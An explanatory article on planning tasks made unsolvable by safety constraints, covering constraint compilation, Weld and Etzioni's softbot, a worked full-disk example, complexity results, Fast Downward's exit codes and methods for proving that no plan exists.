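# When safety constraints make a planning goal unachievable

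## Planning tasks, safety constraints and a worked example

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting situation to a goal. A planner works on a model, which lists what can be true of the world and what each action requires and changes. Users usually want more than the goal. Someone who asks a software agent to free disk space also wants to keep the family photos. When such wishes become hard conditions on the plan, a goal that was easy to reach can become impossible to reach. The user then has to find out whether there is really no plan, which conditions conflict, and what, if anything, to give up.

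### States, actions and plans

The simplest formalism in wide use is STRIPS. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, gives the textbook version, in which a planning task is a tuple ⟨F, I, A, G⟩. F is a finite set of facts. A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment, and all other facts in F are false. I is the initial state, A is the set of actions, and G is the set of facts that make up the goal.

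Each action a has a list of preconditions Pre(a), a list Add(a) of facts it makes true and a list Del(a) of facts it makes false. The agent can apply a in state s only if s contains all of Pre(a), and the new state is then (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a). Facts in neither Add(a) nor Del(a) stay the same. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is applicable in the state produced by the ones before it, and the final state contains all of G. Richer planning languages allow any logical formula as a precondition, and they allow effects that occur only under some condition.

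*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues) defines a dead end as a state from which there is no plan, and an unsolvable task as one whose initial state is a dead end. Unsolvability in this sense is a property of the model and does not depend on whether a planner has searched it.

### Safety constraints and how to build them in

A safety constraint is a condition that every state of an acceptable plan must satisfy, whatever the goal. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard input language of the planning competitions, expresses such constraints with the operator "always". A plan that passes through the states s₀, …, sₙ satisfies "always φ" exactly when φ is true in every one of them. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, give the example of a fragile block that may never have anything on top of it.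 They note that some constraints are safety conditions or legal rules and "not physical limitations", but that every valid plan must still respect them. An agent is physically able to crush the fragile block, and whoever wrote the rule could in principle withdraw it. PDDL3 also has soft constraints, which a plan may violate for a penalty that the user sets. Safety constraints are strong constraints, so a plan that violates one is invalid.

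A planner that has no notion of constraints can still respect them, because it is possible to rewrite a constraint as extra preconditions. Planning researchers call this compiling the constraint away. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, do it with an operation called regression, which works out what must be true before an action for φ to be true after it. To regress φ through action a, replace every fact f in φ with

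Γ_f(a) ∨ (f ∧ ¬Γ_¬f(a))

where Γ_f(a) is the condition under which a makes f true and Γ_¬f(a) the condition under which a makes f false. In words: f will be true afterwards if the action makes it true, or if it is true already and the action does not make it false. The compiler adds the resulting formula to the preconditions of a, so that a is no longer applicable wherever it would lead to a violating state. For the fragile block, the action of putting something on it regresses to "false", and no agent can ever apply it. Actions that leave the block alone keep their old preconditions.

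The compiler first checks whether the initial state violates an "always" constraint. If it does, the task is unsolvable, because no later action can undo the violation. Bonassi and colleagues prove that in all other cases, the compiled task has a plan if and only if the original task has a plan that respects the constraints.

The simplest way to enforce φ, which Steinmetz and colleagues use as a baseline, is to add it to the preconditions of every action and to the goal. The agent can still enter a state that violates φ, but no action applies there and the state does not count as a goal, so entering it is useless. They found this method often ineffective, and one alternative they tested leaves the task unchanged and has the planner discard violating states as it reaches them. In tests by Bonassi and colleagues, the regression method solved 311 of 416 problems, while the best of five other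 approaches solved 235. The regression method does worse on tasks with many objects because it first writes out a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects. In one domain it solved only 22 of 98 problems, and on several of the 98 it never finished writing out the actions. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) describes two compilers that skip this step.

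None of these choices affects which plans survive. Compilation adds preconditions and never takes any away, so every plan for the constrained task is also a plan for the original one. If C is a set of constraints and C′ contains all of C and perhaps more, then

Plans(C′) ⊆ Plans(C).

Adding a constraint can only remove plans, so it may make a solvable task unsolvable but never the reverse. Constraints that each leave the task solvable on their own can also make it unsolvable when combined.

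A constraint can refer only to facts that the model contains. Klassen and colleagues point out that people typically design planning domains by hand for a specific job, often without the symbols needed to represent side effects. If the model of a disk recorded only free space, nobody could write a constraint about the photos stored on it, and a planner could return a plan that satisfied every constraint but destroyed the photos.

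### The softbot that should refuse

Weld and Etzioni (1994) raised this last worry about software agents, or "softbots", in *The First Law of Robotics*. In their motivating example, a softbot is told to bring disk utilization below 90%. It succeeds, but an inspection then reveals that it deleted irreplaceable LaTeX files without backing them up to tape. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, which takes priority over obeying orders. Weld and Etzioni wanted a version of that priority that a classical planner could enforce, and they proposed two kinds of condition.

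The first is dont-disturb(C), which forbids the agent to make C false. To protect files that have no backup, C would be "f is on tape or f is still a file", for every f. A sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation W₀ through situations W₁, …, Wₙ satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that is true in W₀ is also true in each of W₁, …, Wₙ. This condition is weaker than PDDL's "always" because it ignores instances that are false in W₀. If strangers can already read one of the user's private files when the agent starts, the agent need not fix that and only has to avoid exposing more files. Under "always", the task would be unsolvable because the starting situation already violates the constraint.

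Weld and Etzioni chose the weaker form because it makes any set of dont-disturb conditions mutually consistent. An agent can satisfy them all by doing nothing. But doing nothing doesn't achieve the goal, and consistent constraints may still rule out every plan that would.

The second condition, restore(C), is for tidiness. An agent may uncompress a file to search it, provided that it compresses the file again by the end of the plan.

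During planning, the planner tests each effect of each action it considers against each dont-disturb condition. If there is a threat, it has four options:

- Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new harm.
- Confront: the harmful effect occurs only under some condition, and the planner makes sure that the condition is false.
- Evade: the planner arranges for something else to keep the constraint true.
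- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way.

One example is the command that deletes the file paper.tex. The file exists at the start, which rules out disavowal, and the deletion is unconditional, which rules out confrontation. The planner can evade by archiving the file to tape first, or it can refuse to use the command.

The planner routinely rejects individual actions as it searches, but it should refuse the user's request when it has nothing left to try. Weld and Etzioni state explicitly that dont-disturb overrides direct orders, so if the softbot can only reduce disk use by deleting valuable files, it "should refuse to satisfy this request". They rank restore below the user's goal, so if the only way to carry out an order leaves a file uncompressed, the agent carries out the order. It plans for the user's goal first, then works through a list of cleanup goals and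 abandons any that it finds no way to achieve.

The ranking settles what the agent should do when safety and the goal conflict, but it does much less to help the agent detect the conflict. Weld and Etzioni concede that ruling out unsafe actions may force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, "or even fail to halt", in which case the agent never reaches the point of refusing. They also leave trade-offs between harms as one of the open questions at the end of the paper.

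### The full disk

A close relative of the softbot's problem will serve as the running example. A software agent must install a package that needs 4 GB, and the disk has 0 GB free. These are the actions it can take:

| Action | Space freed | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the cache | 1 GB | Nothing the user cares about |
| Upload the photos | none | A copy of the photos is on an outside server |
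| Delete the photos | 3 GB | The photos are no longer on the disk |
| Delete the logs | 2 GB | The logs are gone |
| Delete the old compiler | 1 GB | The compiler is gone |
| Install the package | uses 4 GB | The goal is true |

The user has set four safety constraints:

- C1: the photos always exist somewhere.
- C2: personal files never leave the user's own devices.
- C3: the logs stay.
- C4: the compiler stays.

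No external drive holds a copy of the photos, and no action can create one. The server does not belong to the user. All four constraints are true at the start, so reading them as "always" or as dont-disturb makes no difference for this task.

Yes-or-no facts are enough to represent disk space in this example, because the free space before installation follows from which items remain on the disk. The precondition of installing is a formula listing the combinations of remaining items that leave 4 GB or more free. This avoids numerical state variables, which can make planning much harder. Helmert and Röger (2025) state in *Planning and Optimization*, a lecture course at the University of Basel, that with such variables the existence of a plan is undecidable in most variations, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists.

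If the agent ignores the constraints, it has three routes to the goal:

1. Clear the cache and delete the photos, which frees 1 + 3 = 4 GB. This breaks C1.
2. Clear the cache, upload the photos and then delete them from the disk, which again frees 4 GB. The photos still exist, so C1 holds, but the upload breaks C2.
3. Clear the cache and delete both the logs and the compiler, which frees 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 GB. This breaks C3 and C4.

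Other plans, such as deleting the photos and the compiler but keeping the cache, are no safer. Everything except the photos adds up to exactly 4 GB, so an agent that keeps the photos on the disk must delete all the rest, as in route 3. An agent that removes the photos breaks C2 if it uploaded a copy first and C1 if it did not.

Compiling the constraints shows the same thing action by action. If D means "the photos are on the disk" and S means "the photos are on the server", then C1 is D ∨ S and C2 is ¬S.

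- Deleting the photos makes D false, so D ∨ S regresses to S. The agent may delete the photos only if the server already has them. This is the "evade" option from 1994, with a server in place of the tape.
- Uploading makes S true, so ¬S regresses to "false". The agent may never upload, and the server copy that the previous line requires can never come about.
- C3 and C4 regress to "false" for deleting the logs and deleting the compiler.

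Clearing the cache is the only action left that frees space. The agent can reach only two states, the one it started in and one with 1 GB free, which is 3 GB short of the goal. The task is unsolvable under all four constraints together, although it would be solvable under any one of them alone. Finding which of the four conflict requires a separate calculation.

### How hard the question is in general

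The disk example is small enough to check by hand. Leaving the package aside, the model has five yes-or-no facts, so it has 2⁵ = 32 possible states. Each additional fact doubles that number, so a model with 100 facts, which is not large, has more than 10³⁰.

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a propositional task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in the class, because an algorithm that solved it quickly could be used to solve every other problem in PSPACE quickly.

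The memory bound is less obvious than it sounds, because the plan itself may be far too long to write down. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states, and a plan need not visit any state twice, so the shortest plan has at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps, but it may have nearly that many. Bylander's procedure determines whether a plan exists without storing the plan. To check whether the agent can get from state X to state Y in at most N steps, it tries every state M as a midpoint and checks whether the agent can get from X to M in half the steps and from M to Y in the other half. It checks each half the same way. About n halvings reduce the problem to single steps, so the procedure only has to store about n states at a time, though it can take an extremely long time to run.

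For the other half, Bylander showed how to turn any computation with bounded memory into a planning task. In the version that Helmert and Röger teach, the task has one action for each combination of a machine rule and a tape cell, and it has a plan exactly when the machine accepts its input.

Therefore, no algorithm decides plan existence in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE, which few believe but nobody has disproved. The problem stays PSPACE-complete even when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* that the exact complexity is still unknown for one precondition and one effect. Tasks whose actions have no preconditions are one of the few easy cases in Bylander's analysis. Compiling a safety constraint into a task adds preconditions, so it can take the task out of this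 easy class. Safety constraints do not make the general problem harder than PSPACE, because the midpoint procedure can skip every state that violates one.

These results describe the worst case. Planners solve many large tasks quickly, and Bylander set aside heuristic methods that work on most instances. If P and PSPACE differ, his theorem rules out a method that is fast on every task. On some tasks a planner will run out of time without finding a plan, but this alone does not show that the task is unsolvable.

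## Telling "no plan was found" from "no plan exists"

A planner can label a planning task "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown". It needs a plan to justify "solvable", and anyone can check that plan by stepping through its actions. "Unsolvable" requires an argument that rules out every possible plan. A planner that has neither can only answer "unknown".

Researchers call a planner complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A classical task has finitely many states, so a complete planner could in principle determine whether any such task is solvable, but this may take more time and memory than anyone has.

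### How a search ends without a plan

Most planners search through states. They keep a list of states they have reached but not yet explored, which at first contains only the initial state. The planner repeatedly takes a state off the list, applies every action possible there, and adds each resulting state it has not reached before. If the list empties and the planner has not found a goal state, it has explored every state the agent can reach, so no plan exists. On the full disk, the list empties after two states.

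This reasoning fails if the planner runs out of time or memory with states still on the list. In *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency*, Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg (2013) gave several standard planners six unsolvable tasks, with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. The planners detected that one of the six was unsolvable, and on that task blind search was considerably faster than the planners with heuristics (estimates of the distance to the goal that guide the search). Another task encoded a logical formula that required the same variable to be both true and false. Every planner ran out of memory on it, while a proof technique that examines a few variables at a time needed 15 milliseconds. Bäckström and colleagues note that every task in the planning competitions up to then had a solution, so developers had been tuning their planners to find plans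 that they knew existed.

The reasoning also fails if the planner discarded a state that could have led to the goal. Skipping states the planner has already seen, or states that violate a safety constraint, does no harm. Many planners also skip states that a heuristic rates as infinitely far from the goal. This is harmless only if the heuristic never gives that rating to a state from which a plan exists, and some heuristics make this mistake.

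For example, Fast Downward, a widely used open-source planner, includes a form of enforced hill-climbing, which searches outward from the current state until it finds one with a better heuristic value, moves there and starts again. Fast Downward's version does not pass through states it encountered in earlier rounds. In *EHC can fail to find a solution on undirected state spaces*, the user dawson-tomasz (2026) reported that it failed on a small solvable task in Blocksworld, a standard test domain about stacking blocks that has no dead ends. The user's explanation was that the only way to a better state can run through these excluded states, in which case the algorithm runs out of states to explore and stops. Malte Helmert, one of the developers, confirmed the failure but not yet the cause.

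### Trying one plan length after another

Some planners translate the question "is there a plan with k steps?" into a logical formula instead of searching through states. They pass the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make it true. If there are none, the planner tries a larger k. Failure at every length up to 50 proves that there is no plan of 50 steps or fewer, but there might still be a longer one.

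Once k reaches an upper bound on the length of a shortest plan, the failures together prove that no plan exists. For a task with n Boolean variables, that bound is 2ⁿ − 1, which is also used in Bylander's midpoint procedure. For n = 30, it is 1,073,741,823. Trying every length at one second each would take 34 years, and the formulas also grow with k. A planner whose encoding allows idle steps could test only the longest length, but its formula would need 30 variables for each of 2³⁰ states, about 32 billion, plus more for the actions.

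The method makes this hopeless, since a task with 30 binary variables is small for a search through states. A table with one bit for each of the 2³⁰ states takes about 134 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can use it to mark the reachable states.

The SAT approach can prove a task unsolvable by ruling out every plan length up to an upper bound, so tighter bounds make it more useful. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) describes one such bound, the diameter of the state space, which is the number of steps in the shortest route between the two states that are furthest apart. In *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths*, Abdulaziz and Berger (2020) compute upper bounds that are in many cases orders of magnitude better than those of earlier techniques.

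The maximum number of steps a task can require may be well below 2ⁿ − 1. Edelkamp and colleagues studied tasks in which each action has one precondition and one effect. With six variables, the general bound is 63 steps, but they found a task of this kind that needs 39 and verified that none needs more. With seven variables, they found a task that needs 50 steps but could not prove that none needs more, so the maximum for seven is still unknown.

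### Fast Downward's exit codes

When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, which other software can read. Fast Downward user rpgoldman (2012) pointed out in *Revise exit status from search* that scripts could not use this number to tell an exhausted search from a crash. The developers introduced separate codes the following year. The main search codes, listed below, come from the planner's documentation, *Exit Codes*, except for code 13, which is more recent.

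| Code | How the search ended | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It found a plan | Solvable |
| 11 | It proved that there is no plan | Unsolvable |
| 12 | It stopped without a plan and may have missed one | Unknown |
| 13 | It proved that no plan costs less than a set bound | Unknown, unless the user only wants plans below that bound |
| 22 | It ran out of memory | Unknown |
| 23 | It ran out of time | Unknown |

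Codes in the thirties stand for errors such as malformed input, and they carry no information about whether the task has a plan.

For years, code 11 was very rare, because returning it requires knowing whether the search algorithm and heuristic could have missed a plan, and the planner's source code did not contain this information. jendrik (2013) proposed adding it in *Add more information about heuristics and searches to the code*, but the developers closed the request in 2021 without pursuing it. In the meantime, only hill-climbing returned code 11. Other searches returned code 12 even when they had exhausted the space, which was overcautious but never wrong.

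The planner's printed message was less precise. In *Newbe question about searches*, Trappmann (2021) knew that a sliding puzzle had solutions of under 80 steps, but Fast Downward's best plan had 112. Several of its searches ended with code 12 and the message "Completely explored state space -- no solution!" Helmert explained that after the first plan, the remaining searches look only for better ones, so the message meant only that this particular approach had found no better plan, not that none existed.

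In *Analyse whether a configuration guarantees completeness*, gabi (2026) asked for the planner to report unsolvability in more cases. The developers then returned to the problem in February 2026, when they added completeness checks, introduced code 13 and wrote tests that run different searches on one small unsolvable task. Blind search with the A* algorithm should return code 11, because it proves that the task is unsolvable. Hill-climbing and a search that considers only the actions its heuristic prefers should both return code 12, because neither proves it.

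In the same month, a developer found a setting in which the planner discarded states unsafely even though the user had turned this off. simon (2026) reported in *Unwanted unsafe pruning* that the planner declared the initial state of a solvable task a dead end and printed that it had completely explored the state space. An answer of "unsolvable" is therefore only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert observed that independent tools routinely check plans but that nothing comparable existed for claims of unsolvability, so they set out to build it.

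### Testing whether the constraints are to blame

If the planner proves that a task with safety constraints is unsolvable, the constraints may be the reason, or the goal may be unachievable even without them. To find out, the agent can remove all the safety constraints from the model and run the planner again. This second run is only for diagnosis, and the agent must not carry out any plan it produces.

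For the full disk, the second run finds a plan that clears the cache, deletes the photos and installs the package, so the first run failed because of the constraints. If the package needed 10 GB, the second run would fail too, because deleting everything frees only 7 GB. In that case, an agent that skipped the second run might ask the user to give up the photos even though the package still wouldn't fit.

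Either run can also end in "unknown", which gives these combinations:

| With constraints | Without constraints | What the agent may report |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Solvable | There is a plan that respects every constraint. |
| Unsolvable | Solvable | No plan respects all the constraints. The goal is reachable only by violating at least one. |
| Unsolvable | Unsolvable | The goal is out of reach, and dropping constraints would not help. |
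| Unsolvable | Unknown | No plan respects all the constraints. Dropping them may or may not help. |
| Unknown | Solvable | The agent found a plan that violates a constraint. There may also be a safe one. |
| Unknown | Unknown | The agent found no plan and cannot say whether one exists. |

The other combinations cannot occur, or the agent can resolve them at once. Constraints only remove plans, so a safe plan shows that both tasks are solvable, and a proof that the unconstrained task is unsolvable shows that the constrained task is too. The agent should also check any plan from the unconstrained run against the constraints, because a plan that satisfies them all shows that the constrained task is solvable.

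The combination most open to misuse is "unknown" with the constraints and "solvable" without them. Weld and Etzioni warned that safe plans may lie much deeper in the search than unsafe ones, so a planner with a time limit can quickly find an unsafe plan and then run out of time looking for a safe one. In that case, the agent doesn't know whether the constraints make the goal impossible. If it tells the user that they do, the user may give up a constraint unnecessarily. The agent can truthfully report how long it searched and that it found only an unsafe plan, and the user can then decide whether to let it search for longer.

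### Tasks that no planner can always settle

Giving a planner more time does not always settle whether a plan exists. Hybrid systems, such as a rover whose battery drains as it drives, combine discrete actions with continuous change. Planning for them is undecidable in general, as is most planning with numerical state variables, so any planner for such tasks that never gives a wrong answer must sometimes answer "unknown" or run forever. Sarwar (2025) notes in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* that when a planner fails on a hybrid task, it is unclear whether the task has no plan or the planner has run into undecidability.

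One option is to ask only whether a plan exists within a fixed number of actions. In *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, Sarwar and Ray (2025) make this limit part of the task and call a task unsolvable if no plan stays within it. Fast Downward now marks this kind of result with code 13. The result is useful if the limit is real (a rover can only do so much before nightfall), but someone who reads "unsolvable" without the definition will think that no plan of any length exists.

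Another approach is to accept only the tasks that a method can handle. The 2025 paper *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* includes a procedure that works out the range of values each numerical variable can take. If the procedure cannot find finite limits for a variable, the program rejects the task "with no verdict".

### Proving that a robot cannot get there

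Motion planning for robots has the same problem in a continuous space. Each point in the configuration space represents one setting of all the robot's joints. Some settings make the robot collide with something, and the planner must find a path that avoids them. A safety rule such as "keep the arm out of the area around the operator" can be modeled as one more obstacle.

Most practical motion planners sample configurations at random and connect those that are free of collisions. These planners usually guarantee probabilistic completeness, which *Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, a 2023 review, defines to mean that if a path exists, the planner will find one as time goes to infinity. If no path exists, the planner keeps sampling and, on its own, never proves that the goal is unreachable. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility*, a 2025 paper,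 notes that "a timeout is not a guarantee of infeasibility".

Researchers have therefore developed separate infeasibility proofs. Li and Dantam (2024), in *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs*, define one as a closed surface in the configuration space that lies entirely inside the obstacles and has the start on one side and the goal on the other. Any path between them would have to cross the surface, where the robot would collide. To find such a surface, their program runs alongside a sampling planner and sorts the planner's samples into those that connect to the start (or the goal) and all the others. It trains a classifier to separate the two groups, takes the boundary between them as a candidate, cuts it into small pieces and checks that each piece is inside an obstacle. Given enough time, the combined program returns either a path or a proof. In an earlier version, which worked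 for arms with up to five joints, cutting and checking took more than 95% of the running time. Moving these steps to graphics processors made constructing proofs about a hundred times faster, and Li and Dantam ran experiments with up to six joints.

In *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026) trace the boundaries of the obstacles directly, which also lets them identify the obstacles that form the barrier. Their method certified infeasibility within seconds for arms with four joints and in under four minutes for arms with five. Each certificate holds only at the resolution of the tracing, and coarser tracing is faster but may miss a narrow passage. They still describe reliable certificates in high-dimensional spaces as an open problem.

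### A proof about the model

Even a correct proof that a task is unsolvable applies only to the planner's model of the task. Suppose the user of the full disk plugs in an external drive, but the model has no action for copying files to it. The planner will still correctly prove that the task is unsolvable in its model, although a person could move the photos and install the package in a few minutes. A wrong initial fact has the same effect. If the model records 0 GB free when another program has just released 4 GB, the agent will refuse a task it could do immediately.

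A modeling error that makes a solvable task provably unsolvable is hard to notice because the agent has no plan to try. The error can go undetected until someone questions the model. When an error instead makes an unsolvable task look solvable, the agent tries the plan and some step fails.

In some applications, this mistake is the dangerous one. Bäckström and colleagues mention penetration testing, where a planner plays the attacker and a computer system counts as safe if the planner has no plan for breaking in. If the model lacks an action that real attackers can use, the proof that no plan exists is still correct for the model, and the system's owners will rely on it even though attackers may be able to break in.

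A proof of unsolvability can hold despite some errors in the model. If the model allows more than the world does, any plan that works in reality also works in the model, so a proof that the model has no plan applies to reality too. Li and Dantam, for example, consider only collisions and ignore other physical limits. If they model the obstacles correctly, an arm with no collision-free path cannot reach its goal, however strong its motors are.

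## Proving that no plan exists

The most direct way to prove a task unsolvable is to explore every reachable state, but on large tasks the planner runs out of time or memory first. Other methods look for a shorter proof, such as a simplified version of the task that has no plan, or a quantity that no action can lower but that is lower in every goal state than in the initial state. Either one proves that the original task is unsolvable, but when most of these methods find no proof, the task may still be unsolvable.

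### Why distance estimates do not help

Fast planners get much of their speed from heuristics that estimate how far each state is from the goal. If a plan exists, good estimates lead the planner to it early. If none exists, the planner must rule out every reachable state, so a better search order saves nothing. Only an infinite estimate helps, because it marks a state as a dead end and lets the planner skip it, along with any states reachable only through it. If the initial state gets an infinite estimate, no search is needed.

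Hoffmann, Kissmann and Torralba (2014), in *“Distance”? Who Cares?*, define an unsolvability heuristic as one that gives each state either 0 or ∞, and gives ∞ only if there is no plan from that state. They argue that planning researchers had always treated dead-end detection as a by-product of estimating distances. A heuristic built only to detect dead ends can discard information about distance, which leaves more time and memory for determining whether the goal is reachable.

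### Ignoring what actions delete

A relaxed task is a simplified version of a planning task in which every plan for the original still works. So if the relaxed task has no plan, neither does the original. Finding a plan for the relaxed task doesn't show whether the original has one, because that plan may depend on the simplification.

The commonly used relaxation that takes the least computation ignores every action's delete list, so a fact stays true once it becomes true. To check whether this relaxed task has a plan, the planner starts with the facts of the initial state and adds the effects of every action whose preconditions it has already collected. It repeats this until no new facts appear, which takes at most about as many rounds as there are facts. If a goal fact is still missing, the original task is unsolvable.

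This is enough for the full disk. STRIPS preconditions can only require facts to be true, so the model needs extra facts such as "the cache is gone". It also needs four versions of the installation action, one for each minimal combination of removals that frees at least 4 GB:

- the photos and the cache
- the photos and the compiler
- the photos and the logs
- the cache, the logs and the compiler

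With all four safety constraints compiled in, clearing the cache is the only action that ever applies, so the planner adds only "the cache is gone". Every version of the installation requires the photos or the logs to be gone, so the package is never installed.

The method fails after a small change to the task. Suppose the user withdraws C1 and C2 and makes "the photos are on the disk" part of the goal. The task is still unsolvable, because C3 and C4 protect the logs and the compiler, and no action restores deleted photos. But in the relaxed task, deleting the photos makes "the photos are gone" true without making "the photos are on the disk" false. The agent can then clear the cache, install the package and still have the photos.

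The relaxed task also ignores the use of resources, so a truck that starts with a full tank still has a full tank however far it drives. Hoffmann and colleagues tested hmax, a heuristic based on this relaxation, on 25 delivery tasks in which the trucks had too little fuel, and it proved none of them unsolvable.

More elaborate heuristics often detect no dead ends that hmax misses. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that this is true of three popular families, including the one based on landmarks (facts that every plan must make true at some point), which contains a heuristic called LM-cut. In *Fast Downward Aidos*, Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues (2016) describe a planner that won a 2016 competition for proving unsolvability. They left LM-cut out of most of their tests because hmax gives the same infinite estimates faster. They also left out several heuristics whose estimates are always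 finite, since these can never rule out a state.

### Reasoning about pairs of facts

A planner can repair the mistake about the photos by tracking which pairs of facts can be true together, a method called h². It starts with all pairs that are true in the initial state. An action can make a new pair {p, q} true by adding both facts. It can also add p and leave q alone, provided the planner has already found that q can be true together with each of the action's preconditions. If some pair of goal facts never becomes reachable, the task is unsolvable.

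In the changed disk task, that pair is "the package is installed" and "the photos are on the disk". C3 and C4 leave only the versions of the installation that need the photos to be gone. Nothing makes "the photos are gone" and "the photos are on the disk" true together, so no installation can leave the photos in place. h² therefore proves the task unsolvable.

But h² can be fooled in turn. Suppose there are no safety constraints, and the goal is to have the package installed with both the photos and the logs on the disk. Every pair of goal facts is reachable:

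- The agent can install the package and keep the photos by deleting everything else.
- It can install the package and keep the logs by deleting the photos and the cache.
- The photos and the logs are both on the disk at the start.

The conflict involves all three goal facts, and h² never looks at three together. The same procedure applied to triples, h³, does find it.

Computing time rises quickly with larger combinations of facts. A task with 1,000 facts has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. In the 2013 tests by Bäckström and colleagues, h² proved four of the six tasks unsolvable, and the version that considers only single facts proved none. One of the four had a robot in a grid of rooms, where the key to room A was in room B and the key to room B was in room A. h² took 8 seconds on this task, and h³ took more than 24 minutes.

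A planner can avoid the explosion by tracking only the combinations that matter. Haslum's *Adapting h++ for Proving Plan Non-Existence* describes a planner that starts with the relaxation that ignores deletions, finds a plan for it and checks whether that plan works in the real task. If it doesn't, the planner strengthens the relaxed task and tries again. If the real task is unsolvable, this process is guaranteed to end with a relaxed task that has no plan, though the relaxed task may grow exponentially before then.

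Even when h² doesn't prove that no plan exists, it can identify pairs of facts that can never be true together. If an action's preconditions include such a pair, the agent can never apply the action, so the planner can remove it before any other method starts.

### Leaving out variables

Most modern planners group facts into variables with several values, such as the location of a truck. This allows another kind of relaxed task, called a projection. The planner keeps a few of the variables and erases the others from the initial state, the goal and every action. Every plan for the original task still works in the projection, so if the projection has no plan, the original task has none. If the planner keeps few enough variables, it can explore the whole projection.

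One task from Bäckström and colleagues shows why projection can be so effective. A truck and two packages are at location a, and both packages have to go to location b. The road is one-way and the truck can carry only one package at a time, so one package has to stay behind. The task also includes a separate road network in which another truck has to deliver eight packages between eight locations, which is easy. A planner that searches the whole task may have to combine each state of the impossible part with each of the 8⁸, or about 17 million, arrangements of the eight packages. The projection only needs the first truck's location, whether it is loaded, and the locations of its two packages.

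The planner does not know in advance which variables to keep. Bäckström and colleagues simply try every set of one variable, then every set of two, and so on up to some size k. They call a task variable k-consistent if every projection onto k variables has a plan. With n variables, m actions and at most d values per variable, checking one size takes time in the order of

C(n, k) · d²ᵏ · m

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables out of n. For a fixed k this is polynomial, but the exponent grows with k, and they prove that an algorithm without this drawback is unlikely to exist.

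The planner can skip two kinds of variable sets. It skips sets without a goal variable, because the empty plan solves their projections, and sets that no action connects, because they break up into smaller sets it has already checked. For the truck task, which has 14 variables, this cut the number of four-variable sets from 1,001 to 141, and the proof took about a tenth of a second. The method proved all six test tasks unsolvable, and the hardest needed sets of seven variables.

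A planner can also pick fewer, larger sets. iPDB, a method that chooses sets to improve its distance estimates, was much faster than the systematic check on three of the six tasks (0.4 seconds instead of 62 on one) but failed on the other three.

Some unsolvable tasks have a plan in every projection that leaves out a variable. In an example by Bäckström and colleagues, n switches are arranged in a circle, and turning on a switch requires the one before it to be on. All are off at the start, and the goal is to turn one on. Leaving out any switch removes the precondition of the next one, so the projection has a plan, and proving the task unsolvable this way requires all n variables. A search and the test that ignores deletions both prove it immediately, because no action applies in the initial state.

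Projections can work much better when combined with facts about what cannot be true together. Bäckström and colleagues tried a Blocksworld task in which block A had to be on block B and B on A. Without extra information, the proof needed six variables, and the method ran out of memory with eight blocks. They then discarded all states that violated mutual exclusions Fast Downward had already found, such as states with a block in two places at once. The proof then needed only three variables, and the method handled 64 blocks in about five minutes, compared with 16 blocks for h² alone.

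### Storing dead ends for later use

A projection with a plan can still be useful, because some of its other states may be dead ends. Pommerening and Seipp (2016), in *Fast Downward Dead-End Pattern Database*, collect these dead ends before the search begins. For each small set of variables, their planner finds the reachable states of the projection that have no path to the goal. It stores only these states, without the distances that an ordinary pattern database would keep.

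Each stored entry is a partial state, such as "the truck is at b and package 2 is at a". If the search reaches a state that matches an entry, the planner discards it, whatever the values of the other variables. If the initial state matches, the task is unsolvable and the planner stops. The collection phase ends after 900 seconds, at 10 million entries or when no useful sets of variables remain. The search that follows can still prove the task unsolvable, often quickly, because the stored dead ends cut off most of the states.

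### Merging and shrinking

Merge-and-shrink avoids having to choose a few variables by including all of them in a coarser form. Torralba, Hoffmann and Kissmann (2016), in *MS-Unsat and SimulationDominance*, describe the steps:

1. For each variable, build a small graph with one node for each value and an arrow for each action that changes or requires it.
2. Merge two graphs into one that has a node for every combination of their nodes.
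3. Shrink the graphs by treating several nodes as one, so that they stay small enough to store.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is only one graph.

If the final graph has no path from the node of the initial state to a goal node, the task is unsolvable.

The result depends on which nodes the planner treats as one. For distance estimates, it can combine nodes without loss only if they have the same distance to the goal. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a planner used only to detect dead ends can combine many more. Suppose an unlimited supply of fuel lets a truck drive from any location to any other and back. The driving actions involve only the truck's location, so no other part of the task can prevent them. If there is a plan starting with the truck in one place, there is also a plan starting with it in any other, so the planner can combine all the locations into a single node. A distance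 heuristic could not combine them without losing the length of the drive.

A second rule applies once the graph includes every variable in the goal. The planner can then combine the goal nodes with every node that has a path to them using only actions that involve variables already in the graph.

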